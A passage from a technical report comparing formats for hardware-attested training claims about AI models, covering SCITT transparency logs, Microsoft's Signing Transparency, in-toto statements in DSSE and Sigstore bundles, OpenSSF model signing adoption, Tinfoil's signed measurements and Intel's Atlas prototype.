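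VerifiableFL goes further and has a separate secure processor sign each record, so the training software never holds a signing key. The complete design needs changes to AMD's firmware, because a virtual machine currently protects its requests to the secure processor with a key kept in memory. Guo, Paverd and colleagues therefore tested a slightly weaker version on existing AMD hardware. It slowed training by less than 12% on six models, the largest of which had 124 million parameters.

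### How the prototype performed

The CTS prototype had about 3,500 lines of C++ in the service and 3,000 lines of Python in the client tools. It ran on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), Microsoft's open-source software for keeping one ledger across several TEEs. If one TEE fails, the others continue. A group of members can vote on changes such as new security policies. The prototype used SGX enclaves, Intel's older kind of TEE, which isolates part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

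Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues measured 1,550 claims registered per second and 5,100 receipts produced per second per thread. That registration rate is more than 130 million claims a day, far more than training claims would need. Hashing the files takes longer. In VerifiableFL's tests, hashing 1 GB took 0.69 seconds on a small virtual machine, while creating and signing a report took 4 milliseconds. Hashing a 140 GB checkpoint at the same speed would take about a minute and a half, which is negligible compared with the training time.

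The builds are better evidence for the design than the speed measurements. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues produced attested builds of OpenSSL, the Triton server for running AI models, Open Enclave, CCF and CTS itself. The builds ran in SEV-SNP virtual machines with 32 cores and 64 GB of memory, and each downloaded hundreds of packages before it signed and registered a claim. Moving them into an attested container required changing only a few lines in the container definition files. Delegation therefore works for large, messy jobs that weren't designed for a TEE. But compiling doesn't need GPUs, so these builds didn't test the harder case, where a service must appraise a processor's quote and eight GPU reports together.

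### Microsoft's Signing Transparency

Microsoft has since turned the idea into a product, Microsoft's Signing Transparency (MST), which runs on CCF in SEV-SNP machines. Microsoft describes MST as generally available but limits verification to four of its own services:

- Microsoft Azure Attestation, which appraises hardware evidence
- Azure Key Vault Managed HSM, which stores keys in dedicated hardware
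- Azure confidential ledger
- MST itself

An outside lab that wanted to register training claims would therefore need another service, or its own copy of the software.

For a service team that wants to register a release, Microsoft gives two example payloads:

| Part of the payload | SEV-SNP example | SGX example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Commit and branch | Commit and branch |
| Build | Identifier and number | Identifier and number |
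| Measurements | Container security policy and signed policy fragments | Digests of the enclave, of its signer's key and of its file |

Both are plain JSON with Microsoft's own field names, not in-toto statements, so a program that reads in-toto could not interpret them.

The SEV-SNP example contains a security policy instead of a launch digest. The policy lists the containers that may run in the virtual machine and their permitted commands and settings. Guo and colleagues explain in their work on federated learning that the hardware includes a measurement of this policy in its signed report. An auditor can therefore compare the policy in the log with the report from a running machine.

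Neither example contains a hardware report. Service teams extract the measurements while they build the software and register them before the code runs. In the RATS architecture, the log holds reference values, and the live service produces the evidence later. For a training claim, the evidence must be collected before the virtual machine shuts down at the end of the run. MST is a precedent for publishing the expected measurement of a training image, but its documented payloads don't show how to record that a particular run took place.

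Each signed statement must also have four values in its envelope. The issuer combines a certificate authority with a number that identifies the service's signing key. The subject identifies what the statement describes, and the content type gives the format of the payload. The last value, a security version number (SVN), only increases, so a policy can reject old versions. A lab could use an SVN to retire a checkpoint after finding a fault in its training data.

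SVNs matter because a valid receipt can belong to an outdated claim. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues proposed claims that expire and receipts that prove no newer claim has replaced the old one. Such a receipt might prove that the provider registered a claim three months ago and that the claim was still the latest yesterday. Microsoft's overview of MST says its receipts include these freshness proofs, but Microsoft's technical description lists only a root, an inclusion proof, a position, a signature and an optional timestamp. Going by that description, a reader who needs the latest claim should also search the ledger.

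MST could already help with training claims indirectly. If a lab asks Azure Attestation to appraise its hardware evidence, readers have to trust that verifier's code. The code is in the MST log, and Microsoft describes how to match the logged release to the measurements of the running verifier. This works whichever envelope carries the training claim, so it supports logging verifiers in SCITT more than it supports putting the training claim there.

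### Why CCF has its own receipts

MST's receipts follow SCITT's general format but use a different kind of log entry from the Certificate Transparency tree described earlier. In that tree, each leaf covers only the logged statement. A CCF leaf has three parts:

- the *data hash*, which is the digest of the signed statement
- the *internal transaction hash*, which is the digest of the complete ledger record, including any changes to governance
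- the *internal evidence*, a value of up to 1,024 bytes that the service reveals once the entry is final

To check a receipt, the reader hashes the three parts together to get the leaf's digest. The reader then works up the tree as before, except that the receipt records at each level whether the next digest goes on the left or the right. Finally, the reader checks the service's signature on the resulting root.

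Microsoft gives two reasons for this separate profile, which the documentation still listed as an IETF draft. One is that the leaf covers the whole transaction, so an auditor can check everything the service did, including changes to its own rules, while an ordinary reader can ignore that part.

The other reason is that TEEs have limited memory, so a CCF node writes entries and signatures to disk before the other nodes have agreed on them. The internal evidence stops anyone who reads the disk from assembling a receipt for an entry that the nodes later dropped, because nobody can compute the leaf's digest until the service reveals that evidence.

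The CCF profile makes more work for readers, whose software must support it as well as the standard tree. The profile also doesn't guarantee a date for a training claim, because the timestamp is optional and comes from the signing service.

### Temporary keys in scitt-ccf-ledger

MST is based on scitt-ccf-ledger, an open-source program that grew out of the CTS prototype. IOActive's *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), a review for Microsoft, confirms that each deployment can configure its own registration policies. A lab or a regulator could therefore run a copy with rules for training claims. The project's 2024 README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *scitt-ccf-ledger* page, still described it as early-stage research.

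Delegation works only if the ledger accepts statements signed with a TEE's temporary key. The 2023 prototype accepted them, but the public descriptions don't establish that the current program does. The 2024 README doesn't mention temporary keys. For MST, Microsoft requires each service to have a dedicated signing key in its internal signing system, ESRP, and describes no way to register with a temporary key. A lab should therefore test the current release before it designs a scheme around delegation.

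A lab can use SCITT without that feature. It can have its certificate authority inspect the quote and certify the temporary key, as in the previous section. It could also put the TEE's signed claim in the payload and sign the envelope with its normal key. In both cases, readers or auditors have to check the evidence themselves because the service no longer checks it before logging.

### Trained weights are not code

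Microsoft has enrolled only service software in MST. Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer and one of the CTS authors, presents code transparency in his 2026 slides, *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, as a way to know which software has accessed a customer's data. One could reasonably object that a trained model is a file of weights, and that a system for logging code is of little use for it.

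The objection does not hold for the format, because the IETF standard applies to any type of supply-chain statement. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues also planned for models. In their example, the model provider registers a claim containing the hashes of each new version of the model and its accompanying software.

Each time a user connects to a service in a TEE, the user's software can compare the running code with the log. It can't check a model's weights this way unless the model is served from a TEE whose measured configuration covers them. The method that Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues use for datasets could also cover a checkpoint. A customer of a web service could then follow a chain from the connection to the serving TEE, then to the checkpoint's digest, and then to the training claim. This would let customers tell which model is answering, but only if the company is willing to serve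 its models this way.

Auditing is also harder for weights. When a logged program misbehaves, an auditor can look for the fault in its source, but nobody can read a checkpoint that way, so the auditor has to go back to the training code and data. The claim identifies both by digest, but the files must still exist and be accessible to the auditor. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest that a registration policy could require issuers to keep source material in reputable storage that auditors can read. For a large private dataset, that would be expensive and probably unwelcome.

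VerifiableFL (Guo et al.) raises a more technical objection to existing uses of TEEs for training. A measurement taken at launch describes how a run began, while claims about a model depend on what happened during the run. For instance, a hospital might start with the approved code and then skip the data-cleaning step in one round. Delegation partly answers this objection because the TEE signs its claim at the end of the run and includes the digest of the result, but a single claim per run still gives no detail about the steps in between.

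VerifiableFL produces a hardware-signed record for each step, with digests of the inputs, the code and the outputs. An auditor joins the records into a graph by matching the outputs of one step to the inputs of the next. A skipped step leaves a gap or changes the graph's shape. For synthetic records from 100 participants over 1,000 rounds, checking the signatures and building the graph took 19 seconds, and the records totaled 162 MB.

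Kapil Vaswani is an author of both CTS and VerifiableFL, but VerifiableFL keeps its records in a storage service that doesn't need to be trusted. That is enough for checking one run, because the hardware's signatures reveal altered records and the graph reveals missing ones. However, a lab could still delete every record of a run it wants to hide. A SCITT log could cover that case with one statement per run, containing the digest of the complete graph.

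## The case for in-toto with Sigstore

SCITT lets the issuer decide how to lay out a claim's content, so lab.example's payload in the earlier example had an invented layout. in-toto instead defines a small JSON document with a fixed place for the artifact's digest and a label for the kind of claim. Sigstore provides services that sign these documents and log the signatures. The argument for carrying training claims this way is that software can match a claim to one exact checkpoint, policy engines can act on the label, and model publishers already use the tools. Several large publishers use them to sign finished models, but not to support claims about how they trained those models.

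### The statement

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives the document four fields:

| Field | Content | Required |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | The version of the statement format | Yes |
| `subject` | A list of artifacts, each with one or more digests and an optional name | Yes |
| `predicateType` | A URI that identifies the kind of claim | Yes |
| `predicate` | The claim itself, in the layout that the type prescribes | No |

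Software matches an in-toto statement to an artifact purely by digest. The name is optional, and the parties decide whether it means anything. A statement about a checkpoint therefore still applies if a model hub renames the checkpoint, but it doesn't apply to different weights put under the old name.

An in-toto subject may list digests under several hash algorithms, and a file matches if any one digest does. A verifier that still accepted SHA-1, for which researchers have produced colliding files, could therefore accept a file whose SHA-256 digest does not match. in-toto leaves the producer and consumer to agree on which algorithms to accept, and they should exclude weak ones for a training claim.

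### The DSSE envelope

The statement goes into a DSSE envelope (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which holds the statement's exact bytes, a payload type and the signature. The signer doesn't sign the envelope itself. It signs a string known as the pre-authentication encoding, or PAE, which Sigstore's *package dsse* defines as

PAE(type, payload) = "DSSEv1" + SP + LEN(type) + SP + type + SP + LEN(payload) + SP + payload

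Here + joins the pieces, SP is a single space, and LEN is a length in bytes, written as a decimal number. The payload type for in-toto is 28 characters long, so for a statement of 1,200 bytes the signed string begins like this:

```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 1200 {"_type": ...
```

The lengths fix where the type ends and the payload begins, so moving characters from one to the other changes the string. The signature also covers the type, so nobody can pass off the payload as a document in another format.

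JSON documents with the same meaning can differ in spacing or field order. Some signing schemes therefore rewrite the JSON into a standard form before checking the signature, which is fragile. A DSSE verifier checks the signature against the bytes it received, then parses them.

COSE's Sig_structure gives much the same protection as DSSE, so signature strength is no reason to prefer either envelope. They differ in what the signed part must contain. A SCITT envelope must identify the issuer and the subject in its protected header, while DSSE signs only a type and a payload. A program that receives a DSSE envelope therefore has to open the statement to find out which artifact it concerns, and has to get the signer's name from elsewhere, usually a certificate.

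### Signing with Fulcio and logging in Rekor

Sigstore's usual method is "keyless" signing. There is a key, but the signer uses it once and throws it away:

1. The signing program generates a key pair.
2. The signer logs in with an identity provider through OpenID Connect (OIDC), the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. The provider issues a signed token.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the login identity. The certificate expires within minutes.
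4. The program signs the PAE string and discards the private key.
5. A timestamp authority signs the time together with a digest of the signature.
6. Rekor, Sigstore's append-only log, adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof.
7. The program saves everything in one file, the Sigstore bundle.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the file as three nested layers. The in-toto statement is innermost, the DSSE envelope wraps it, and the bundle adds the certificate chain or public key that a verifier needs. The bundle also contains the log entry, its inclusion proof and the timestamp, so the verifier can check the file without contacting Rekor.

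Because the certificate is so short-lived, a reader who checks the bundle a year later needs the timestamp as proof that the signer used the key before the certificate expired. SCITT leaves a signed registration time optional, but a keyless Sigstore signature can't be verified without a trusted time. This is useful for training claims because the timestamp shows when the claim was signed, though not when the training took place. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* documentation, the AICR command-line tool refuses to sign for the current log if no timestamp authority is available.

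Rekor doesn't keep the statement. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, users should store such documents alongside their artifacts, so lab.example would have to publish the bundle next to the checkpoint. If it later deleted the bundle, the log would still show that lab.example had signed something with a certain digest, but not what it had signed.

### Where the hardware evidence goes

The fine-tuning run produced five digests, a TDX quote and eight GPU reports. in-toto can carry them in the SLSA provenance predicate, the SCAI attribute report, or a predicate type the lab defines itself.

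SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines for supply-chain security, and its provenance predicate describes how somebody built an artifact. Training fits it fairly well:

| Item | Place in the statement |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | `subject` |
| Training code, base model, dataset manifest | List of resolved dependencies |
| Configuration | External parameters |
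| TDX training image | Builder identity |
| TDX quote and GPU reports | No dedicated field |

The problem is the last row. A lab could put the quote among the build's by-products, but a program that reads SLSA provenance can't be expected to look for hardware evidence there, let alone appraise it.

Marcela Melara, a research scientist at Intel, designed SCAI to fill this gap. Melara (2022), in *Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI)*, argues that the existing formats record what went into a build but don't supply enough evidence for the claims they make. A SCAI report is a list of assertions about an artifact, and each assertion has up to four parts:

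- an *attribute*, a short string that gives the property claimed
- the *conditions* under which it holds, such as a compiler flag
- a *target*, the object that has the property, if that isn't the artifact itself
- *evidence*, a reference to something that supports the claim

Only the attribute is required. SCAI also uses "evidence" more loosely than this report does. It can include a vulnerability scan or an auditor's endorsement, but Melara also lists a hardware attestation as an example. In her main scenario, a developer compiles a library inside an Intel SGX enclave. The compiler's report contains an "attested platform" assertion with the enclave's attestation as its evidence, and a second developer's software checks that attestation before importing the library. If a training program replaces the compiler, this is very nearly a training claim.

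The software in lab.example's TEE could write two statements about the same checkpoint, one with SLSA provenance for the inputs and one with a SCAI report for the hardware. The SCAI statement might look like this, with two attribute names from Melara's examples:

```
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "tuned-1",
    "digest": { "sha256": "<checkpoint>" }
  }],
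  "predicateType": "https://in-toto.io/attestation/scai/v0.3",
  "predicate": {
    "attributes": [
      {
        "attribute": "ATTESTED HARDWARE",
        "target": {
          "name": "tdx-training-image",
          "digest": { "sha256": "<image>" }
        },
        "evidence": {
          "name": "tdx-quote-and-gpu-reports",
          "digest": { "sha256": "<evidence file>" }
        }
      },
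      {
        "attribute": "SLSA_PROVENANCE",
        "evidence": {
          "name": "training-provenance",
          "digest": { "sha256": "<SLSA statement>" }
        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The evidence here is a pointer whose digest commits the signer to one exact file, but the lab has to keep that file available. The lab can avoid having to do so by embedding the file's bytes in the reference's content field, since in-toto treats a reference as a pointer only if it lacks that field.

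SCAI's weakness is that the attribute is free text. Melara leaves the acceptable strings to the producer and the consumer, so one lab could write "ATTESTED HARDWARE" and another "TRAINED_IN_TEE" for the same property, and a policy that checks for one would miss the other. The type URI has also changed. *Simplify SCAI predicate TypeURI* (Melara, 2024) removed a redundant element and raised the version number, so a policy that compares the whole string has to list both forms. A written profile could fix both of these small problems, and SCITT needs the same kind of profile for its payload.

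### What a verifier checks

Someone who downloads the checkpoint, the bundle and the evidence file would go through these checks:

1. The certificate chains to a Fulcio root that the reader already trusts.
2. The timestamp is genuine and falls within the certificate's lifetime.
3. The certificate names the expected identity and identity provider.
4. The inclusion proof leads to a root that Rekor signed.
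5. The signature matches the PAE string.
6. The digest of the downloaded checkpoint is among the statement's subjects.
7. The predicate type is one that the reader's policy covers.
8. The predicate satisfies the policy, for example by pointing to approved training code.
9. The evidence file has the right digest, its quote and GPU reports pass appraisal, and the free field in the quote contains the hash of the key that signed the statement.

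The order of the checks matters. Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* describes a verifier that checks the signature before decoding the statement, confirms the digest before considering the type, and applies the policy last. The order is the same for a load test, a code review or a training run.

Cosign, Sigstore's main command-line client, already handles most of the list. In an older demonstration by the company Tinfoil, one Cosign command verifies a TEE's image against its bundle and the expected signer, and another line of script extracts the expected measurements from the predicate. But no general-purpose client does the last check, and SCITT also leaves it out.

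### Tinfoil's signed measurements

Tinfoil runs AI models inside TEEs so that customers can use them without showing their conversations to the company. It is a working example of TEE measurements in Sigstore-signed in-toto statements, although it serves models and doesn't train them. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes the process:

1. Tinfoil commits a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file fixes the virtual machine image, the containers and the model weights.
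2. A GitHub Actions workflow, an automated job on GitHub's machines, builds the release and computes the measurements that the hardware should report.
3. The workflow puts the measurements into a statement, signs it with a Fulcio certificate in the workflow's name, and logs it in Rekor.
4. When a customer connects, Tinfoil's client software fetches the hardware report from the TEE and checks it against the processor maker's root certificate.
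5. The client verifies the Sigstore bundle and compares the expected measurements with the reported ones.
6. The client confirms that the connection uses the key in the hardware report.

The documentation in the December release of Tinfoil's open-source verifier (Tinfoil, 2025) lists the same comparison between a Sigstore-verified measurement and a live one. The program does not connect if any step fails.

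Tinfoil defines its own predicate types for the statement. The type for AMD's SEV-SNP has one register, the launch measurement. The type for Intel's TDX has five, MRTD and four RTMRs, the last of which is empty. This format is compact and exact, but only software written for Tinfoil's types can interpret "register 2". A lab that chose a custom predicate for training would have to publish a verifier with it.

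When a machine in this design starts up, measured code checks every GPU with NVIDIA's attestation tool and aborts if one fails, so a customer who verifies the CPU report has indirectly verified the GPUs. A training image built the same way could publish one hardware report instead of nine, provided that readers trust its startup code.

Tinfoil makes the weights verifiable in a similar way. They load after the machine has started, so the processor doesn't measure them. Tinfoil packages them as a read-only disk volume and records the root of the volume's Merkle tree in the configuration file. The hardware measures that file's digest, and the Linux kernel checks each block of the volume against the root as the machine reads it. A customer can therefore tell which weights are producing the answers. To trace the weights back to a training claim, somebody would have to link two digests, because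 Tinfoil identifies the weights by the disk volume's root and the training claim would identify them by the checkpoint file's digest.

Tinfoil is limited as a precedent for training claims in the same way as Microsoft's Signing Transparency, because the log holds reference values, which a build workflow signs before anything runs. Tinfoil's public record of what ran is in Certificate Transparency logs instead. Each TEE obtains a web certificate that contains a hash of its hardware report, and those logs record the certificate. Tinfoil calls this an audit trail of every startup but says it has no supported tool for reading it. The Atlas prototype came closer to a training record because it logged the fine-tuning itself.

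Tinfoil acknowledges that the log entry proves only which binary GitHub built. To check whether that binary matches the published source, an auditor has to rebuild it. Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) still listed reproducible builds as a goal and counted GitHub, Sigstore and the compiler among the things a customer must trust. The company now says that anyone can reproduce its machine image byte for byte, but a lab can't offer that check for a training run.

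### What the digest and the type contribute

The digest rule gives in-toto an advantage over a bare SCITT statement, in which the issuer can choose any string as the subject. Because in-toto requires a digest and defines how to match it, a program with no prior information about lab.example can check whether a statement applies to the checkpoint on its disk.

Gan and Ghodsi's research system, Sentry, uses the same three layers but computes the digests on the GPU, where the weights already are. Hashing a model of 1.6 billion parameters on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, and Sentry hashed models up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline. Sentry can also record one digest per layer of the network. A lab that fine-tuned only the last few layers could then show that the rest still match the base model, which it couldn't do with a single digest for the whole file.

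Predicate types make policies practical. Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* describes how Teleport can require a program's container image to have signed statements of particular predicate types before it issues the running program an identity. The signers can use either Fulcio or an ordinary key. A company could write a similar rule to reject any model that lacks a SCAI report. in-toto also has a tool that checks SCAI reports and the evidence they refer to against a policy.

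Requiring a statement is much easier than evaluating one, though. A policy engine can confirm that a SCAI report exists, that the right party signed it and that it contains "ATTESTED HARDWARE", but it can't appraise a TDX quote unless someone adds the code and keeps the reference values current. A policy without that appraisal would pass a quote from a machine with known-vulnerable firmware.

Both advantages come from the in-toto statement and don't depend on DSSE or Sigstore. lab.example could put the JSON above in a COSE envelope, register it with a SCITT service, and keep the digest rule and the typed predicate. Adoption is therefore the main reason to use Sigstore's envelope along with the in-toto statement.

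### Who signs models this way

The tools for models are recent. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a library for signing models of any size, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) named and specified the format. An OMS signature covers a list of all the model's files with their digests and is stored in a separate file next to the model. According to the README of *Model Signing*, that file is a Sigstore bundle containing a DSSE envelope with an in-toto statement inside, so a publisher who signs with OMS already uses all three formats.

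However, OMS doesn't require publishers to use Fulcio. It also accepts company certificates, self-signed certificates and bare keys, and publishers have made different choices.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the customer downloads the model, a file called `result.sigstore` and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs one command. Neither Fulcio nor Rekor appears in these steps. The customer learns that NVIDIA signed the files, but gets no proof that the signature is in a public log.

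IBM uses the whole system. It tells users to verify a Granite model by checking for a particular IBM email address and IBM's own identity provider, which is the keyless method. IBM says it signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, though in its instructions it still calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes.

Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, tried signing models in a way that authors would hardly notice. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the prototype, which signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity and records every signature in Sigstore's log. Red Hat distributes a Granite model as a container image, which customers verify with Cosign using Red Hat's public key and the key of a Rekor log.

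| Publisher | What it signs | How readers identify the signer |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | All NVIDIA-published models in NGC | NVIDIA's certificate |
| IBM | Granite 4.0 checkpoints | IBM email address, through Fulcio |
| Kaggle (prototype) | Models that users upload | Uploader's account, through Fulcio |
| Red Hat | A Granite container image | Red Hat's public key |

So the claim about adoption is stronger for the file format than for Fulcio and Rekor, since NVIDIA's documented procedure relies on neither. Every signature in the table concerns only who published a model and whether it has changed since, so a malicious or careless lab could produce the same kind of signature whatever it had trained the model on.

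Publishers could put training claims in OMS itself or in separate statements. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues planned to work with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, to add richer metadata to OMS, including training data sources and the hardware used. The subtitle of the coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also refers to building towards "tamper-proof ML metadata records". In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the project's issue tracker, ralphbean argues instead that the OMS predicate should stay as it is and that provenance should go into separate in-toto statements with their own signatures.

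ralphbean's reasoning is that claims about a model accumulate. An auditor might add a scan six months after release. If the model's signature covered a file that collects such claims, every addition would invalidate the signature. With separate statements, anybody can add one at any time. The cost is that somebody can also remove one, and the model's signature will still verify. ralphbean's answer is that readers who care about a certain claim should have a policy that requires it.

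Putting the training claim in a separate statement from the model signature seems better for hardware-backed claims, because the signers differ. The TEE's key has to sign the training claim, while the lab's release team signs the model. Both statements can carry the checkpoint's digest, and a verifier's policy can require both. NVIDIA or IBM could also add a training claim without changing the signatures they already publish.

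### A login identity and a hardware key

A training claim needs a signature from a key generated inside a TEE. Fulcio certifies that someone logged in, but it doesn't appraise hardware evidence. If an engineer at lab.example logs in and signs, the certificate names the engineer, and it would be the same for a key on the engineer's laptop.

But the certificate can name an automated workload instead of a person. Tinfoil's statements carry the identity of a GitHub workflow, because GitHub issues OIDC tokens to automated jobs. A training TEE could get a *workload identity* in a similar way. It would send its quote to an identity provider, which would appraise the quote and issue a token for "approved training image at lab.example". Fulcio would then certify the TEE's key under that name.

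Readers who accepted the name would be trusting the identity provider as their verifier, much as they would trust lab.example's certificate authority in the SCITT version. IBM runs an identity provider for its model signatures, and OpenSSF suggests that model hubs become providers too, but as far as their documentation shows, neither checks hardware evidence. The public Fulcio accepts tokens only from providers its operators have approved, so a lab with a new kind of provider would have to get approval or run its own Fulcio.

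The certificate expires within minutes and a training run can last weeks, so the TEE has to request the certificate at the end, when the checkpoint is ready. The TEE needs a network connection and a valid token at that moment. This timing also fits the precaution of generating the signing key as late as possible.

The other reply is to do without Fulcio. Sigstore also supports self-managed keys. NVIDIA's documentation for AICR describes signing with a key from a key-management service: the bundle then contains a public key instead of a Fulcio certificate, while the log entry and the timestamp stay the same. A TEE could sign with its own key in this way, and the quote in the predicate would vouch for the key. Tekton (2025) describes something related for Tekton Chains, which signs build records on Kubernetes clusters, and uses confidential computing to protect the signing secrets. (If a copy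 of such a key exists outside the TEE, a signature no longer proves that the TEE made it, so a training claim needs a key that never leaves.)

A self-managed key doesn't identify the lab. The reader knows that some genuine TEE ran a certain image, but not that lab.example vouches for the result. The lab can vouch for it with its ordinary model signature over the same digest. Standard tools also expect the reader to know the right public key in advance. Here the reader has to appraise the quote and then take the key from it, which again requires extra code.

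lab.example could also avoid the TEE's key altogether. The free field in the hardware report has 64 bytes, and a SHA-256 digest takes up 32. The software in the TEE could join the five digests in a fixed order, hash them, and put the result in the field instead of the hash of a public key. The hardware's signature would then cover the claim directly, and lab.example could sign the statement outside the TEE with its usual identity, in a DSSE or COSE envelope. The profile would have to specify the exact order and encoding of the digests, because a reader who joined them differently would get a different hash and reject a genuine claim.

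## The case for combining the two, and for using other formats

A lab could combine SCITT and in-toto by putting an in-toto statement in a COSE envelope and registering it, as the previous section suggested. This would add a signed issuer and subject, a published registration policy and a receipt to what in-toto offers. However, no published profile or tool appears to do this for training claims, and researchers who have built attested training systems have mostly used other formats.

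### Content that SCITT left to other formats

SCITT's founders never planned to define what a claim contains. Slides from a preliminary IETF meeting in June 2022 put the formats for bills of materials (lists of a product's components) out of scope and took COSE as given for the outer envelope. RFC 9943, by Birkholz and colleagues, keeps that division and lists six formats that a software payload might use, including in-toto and SLSA. Jon Geater, one of the group's chairs, stressed in July 2023 that SCITT does not look into the payload (IETF minutes, 2023).

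There is less evidence on Sigstore. An unofficial summary of the founding session in July 2022, *scitt* (2022), describes Sigstore as complementary to SCITT, in that Sigstore could generate the claims and SCITT would record them. The official session page, the IETF's *scitt* (2022), links to slides, a chat log and a video but no minutes, and the IETF slides don't mention Sigstore. The remark is therefore weak evidence of any agreement among the participants.

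Joshua Lock and Zachary Newman presented Sigstore to the SCITT group in January 2023. The official minutes, the IETF's *Minutes interim-2023-scitt-03* (2023), record a plan to work out technical differences on the mailing list. Newman said that Sigstore's log could take other formats and signatures. Fournet answered that the two projects might have different goals for transparency, and that the solution had layers. Six months later he called Sigstore's focus "very different", because it is about the transparency of signatures. If he is right, the two logs record different things, and a lab could have a reason to use both.

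### An in-toto statement in a COSE envelope

In the previous section, software in lab.example's TEE wrote a SCAI statement about the checkpoint. To register that statement with a SCITT service, the software could put it in an envelope like this:

```
Protected header
   1   algorithm         ES256
   3   content type      application/vnd.in-toto+json
  15   CWT Claims
         1  issuer       https://lab.example
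         2  subject      sha256:<checkpoint>
  33   certificates      TEE key's certificate, then the lab's

Unprotected header       (empty)

Payload                  the SCAI statement, byte for byte

Signature                made with the TEE's private key
```

The payload is the same JSON text that a DSSE envelope would hold, and COSE also signs it as it stands.

The content type is the in-toto media type, which a Go library documented in pkg.go.dev's *intoto* (2025) defines as a constant. DSSE uses the same string as its payload type. A program can therefore identify the payload as an in-toto statement from the COSE header, but must open the payload to find the predicate type. The issuer is a web address because Birkholz and colleagues require a URI when the protected header contains the issuer's certificate.

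SCITT allows any string as the subject and does not require a digest. Deriving the subject from the checkpoint's digest makes up for this, because anyone with the file can then compute the subject without knowing how lab.example names its models. The SLSA statement about the same checkpoint would get the same subject, so a search for it would find both statements.

The digest is now in two places, though, and neither specification requires anyone to compare the two copies. A careless or dishonest issuer could put the digest of checkpoint A in the header and that of checkpoint B in the payload. A log search would then list the statement under A, while an in-toto policy engine would accept it for B. The header also has room for only one subject, while an in-toto statement can list many files. A profile would have to specify which file the header identifies and require verifiers to reject a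 mismatch.

Registration then follows the usual five steps, and the receipt goes under label 394. To use the claim, a reader checks the envelope and the receipt, extracts the payload and applies the in-toto checks. A tool that accepts only DSSE envelopes can't open the file, so someone has to write a step to unwrap it.

Birkholz and colleagues name in-toto as a payload but give no rules for using it, and nobody seems to have published a separate profile. The nearest thing is a more general working demonstration described in minutes from the IETF (2025). A client starts with an artifact, makes a payload, hashes it with the COSE hash envelope, submits it, and attaches the receipt that comes back. The minutes list DataTrails and Microsoft as implementers. An in-toto statement could go through the same sequence, with its media type under label 259, but the service would receive only a digest,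 so it couldn't apply any rule about the predicate.

### Signing before the key disappears

The layers are less separate for a training claim than for ordinary software. A DSSE signature can't be turned into a COSE signature, because the two envelopes sign different bytes. A software publisher who changes format can sign again, but lab.example's signing key exists only inside the TEE and is lost when the virtual machine shuts down. If the software in the TEE signed only a DSSE envelope before then, the lab can't later get a COSE signature from that key.

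As a precaution, the lab can sign the statement in both envelopes at the end of the run and decide later which to publish, or publish both. The second signature takes almost no time, and the same hardware evidence supports both signatures because they come from the same key.

Alternatively, lab.example could place the TEE's DSSE envelope inside a COSE payload and sign that with its ordinary company key. It could do this at any time, even for an old claim. However, the SCITT service has to verify only the outer signature. If its policy requires no other checks, it will log a statement whose inner signature is invalid, so a reader must verify both signatures.

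### C2PA manifests in Atlas

Atlas, the 2025 Intel Labs prototype, combined layers differently. Spoczynski and colleagues put the training record in a C2PA manifest and the manifest in a modified copy of Rekor. The C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) format records who made an image or video and how others edited it. Photographers and news organisations adopted it early, partly in response to deepfakes. Spoczynski and colleagues say its extensible metadata has also made it attractive for tracking datasets and models.

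The choice is a little surprising, because Melara, who designed SCAI for in-toto, is one of the three authors. They discuss in-toto, but as a possible way to write and check policies across a model's lifecycle. C2PA was not an easy option either, because they found support for automatically generating and checking model manifests so poor that they wrote their own Rust library of about 2,300 lines.

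C2PA manifests are signed with COSE, as SCITT statements are, but a SCITT service wouldn't accept one as a signed statement because the C2PA signature header lacks the issuer and subject that SCITT requires. A lab could instead put the manifest in the payload of a SCITT statement, as it could with an in-toto statement.

A training step in Atlas works roughly like this:

1. A client program runs beside the training pipeline in its own container. When the pipeline takes in a dataset or model, the client has a verification service compare it with known-good values from the log.
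2. The pipeline runs in a TEE, and the client hashes everything that goes in and comes out.
3. A separate service collects the TDX attestation and checks the measurements of the software.
4. The client writes a manifest with the digests, hashes of the TDX attestations and the times, and signs it with a key that the TEE generated.
5. The client submits the manifest to the modified Rekor, which checks the C2PA signature and the attestation measurements. It stores the manifest only if both are in order.

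Each record also includes the hash of each verified input's record. A verifier can start from a finished model and follow these hashes back through fine-tuning to data preparation, as far as its policy requires. This resembles the graph of hardware-signed steps in VerifiableFL, except that Atlas puts the records in an append-only log.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried the design on two fine-tuning jobs. One used BERT, an older language model that many companies still run. The other used a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. The reranker job ran on Intel Xeon processors, with Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B as base models. In the BERT job, training overhead was under 8%, and most of it came from generating manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, but caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half.

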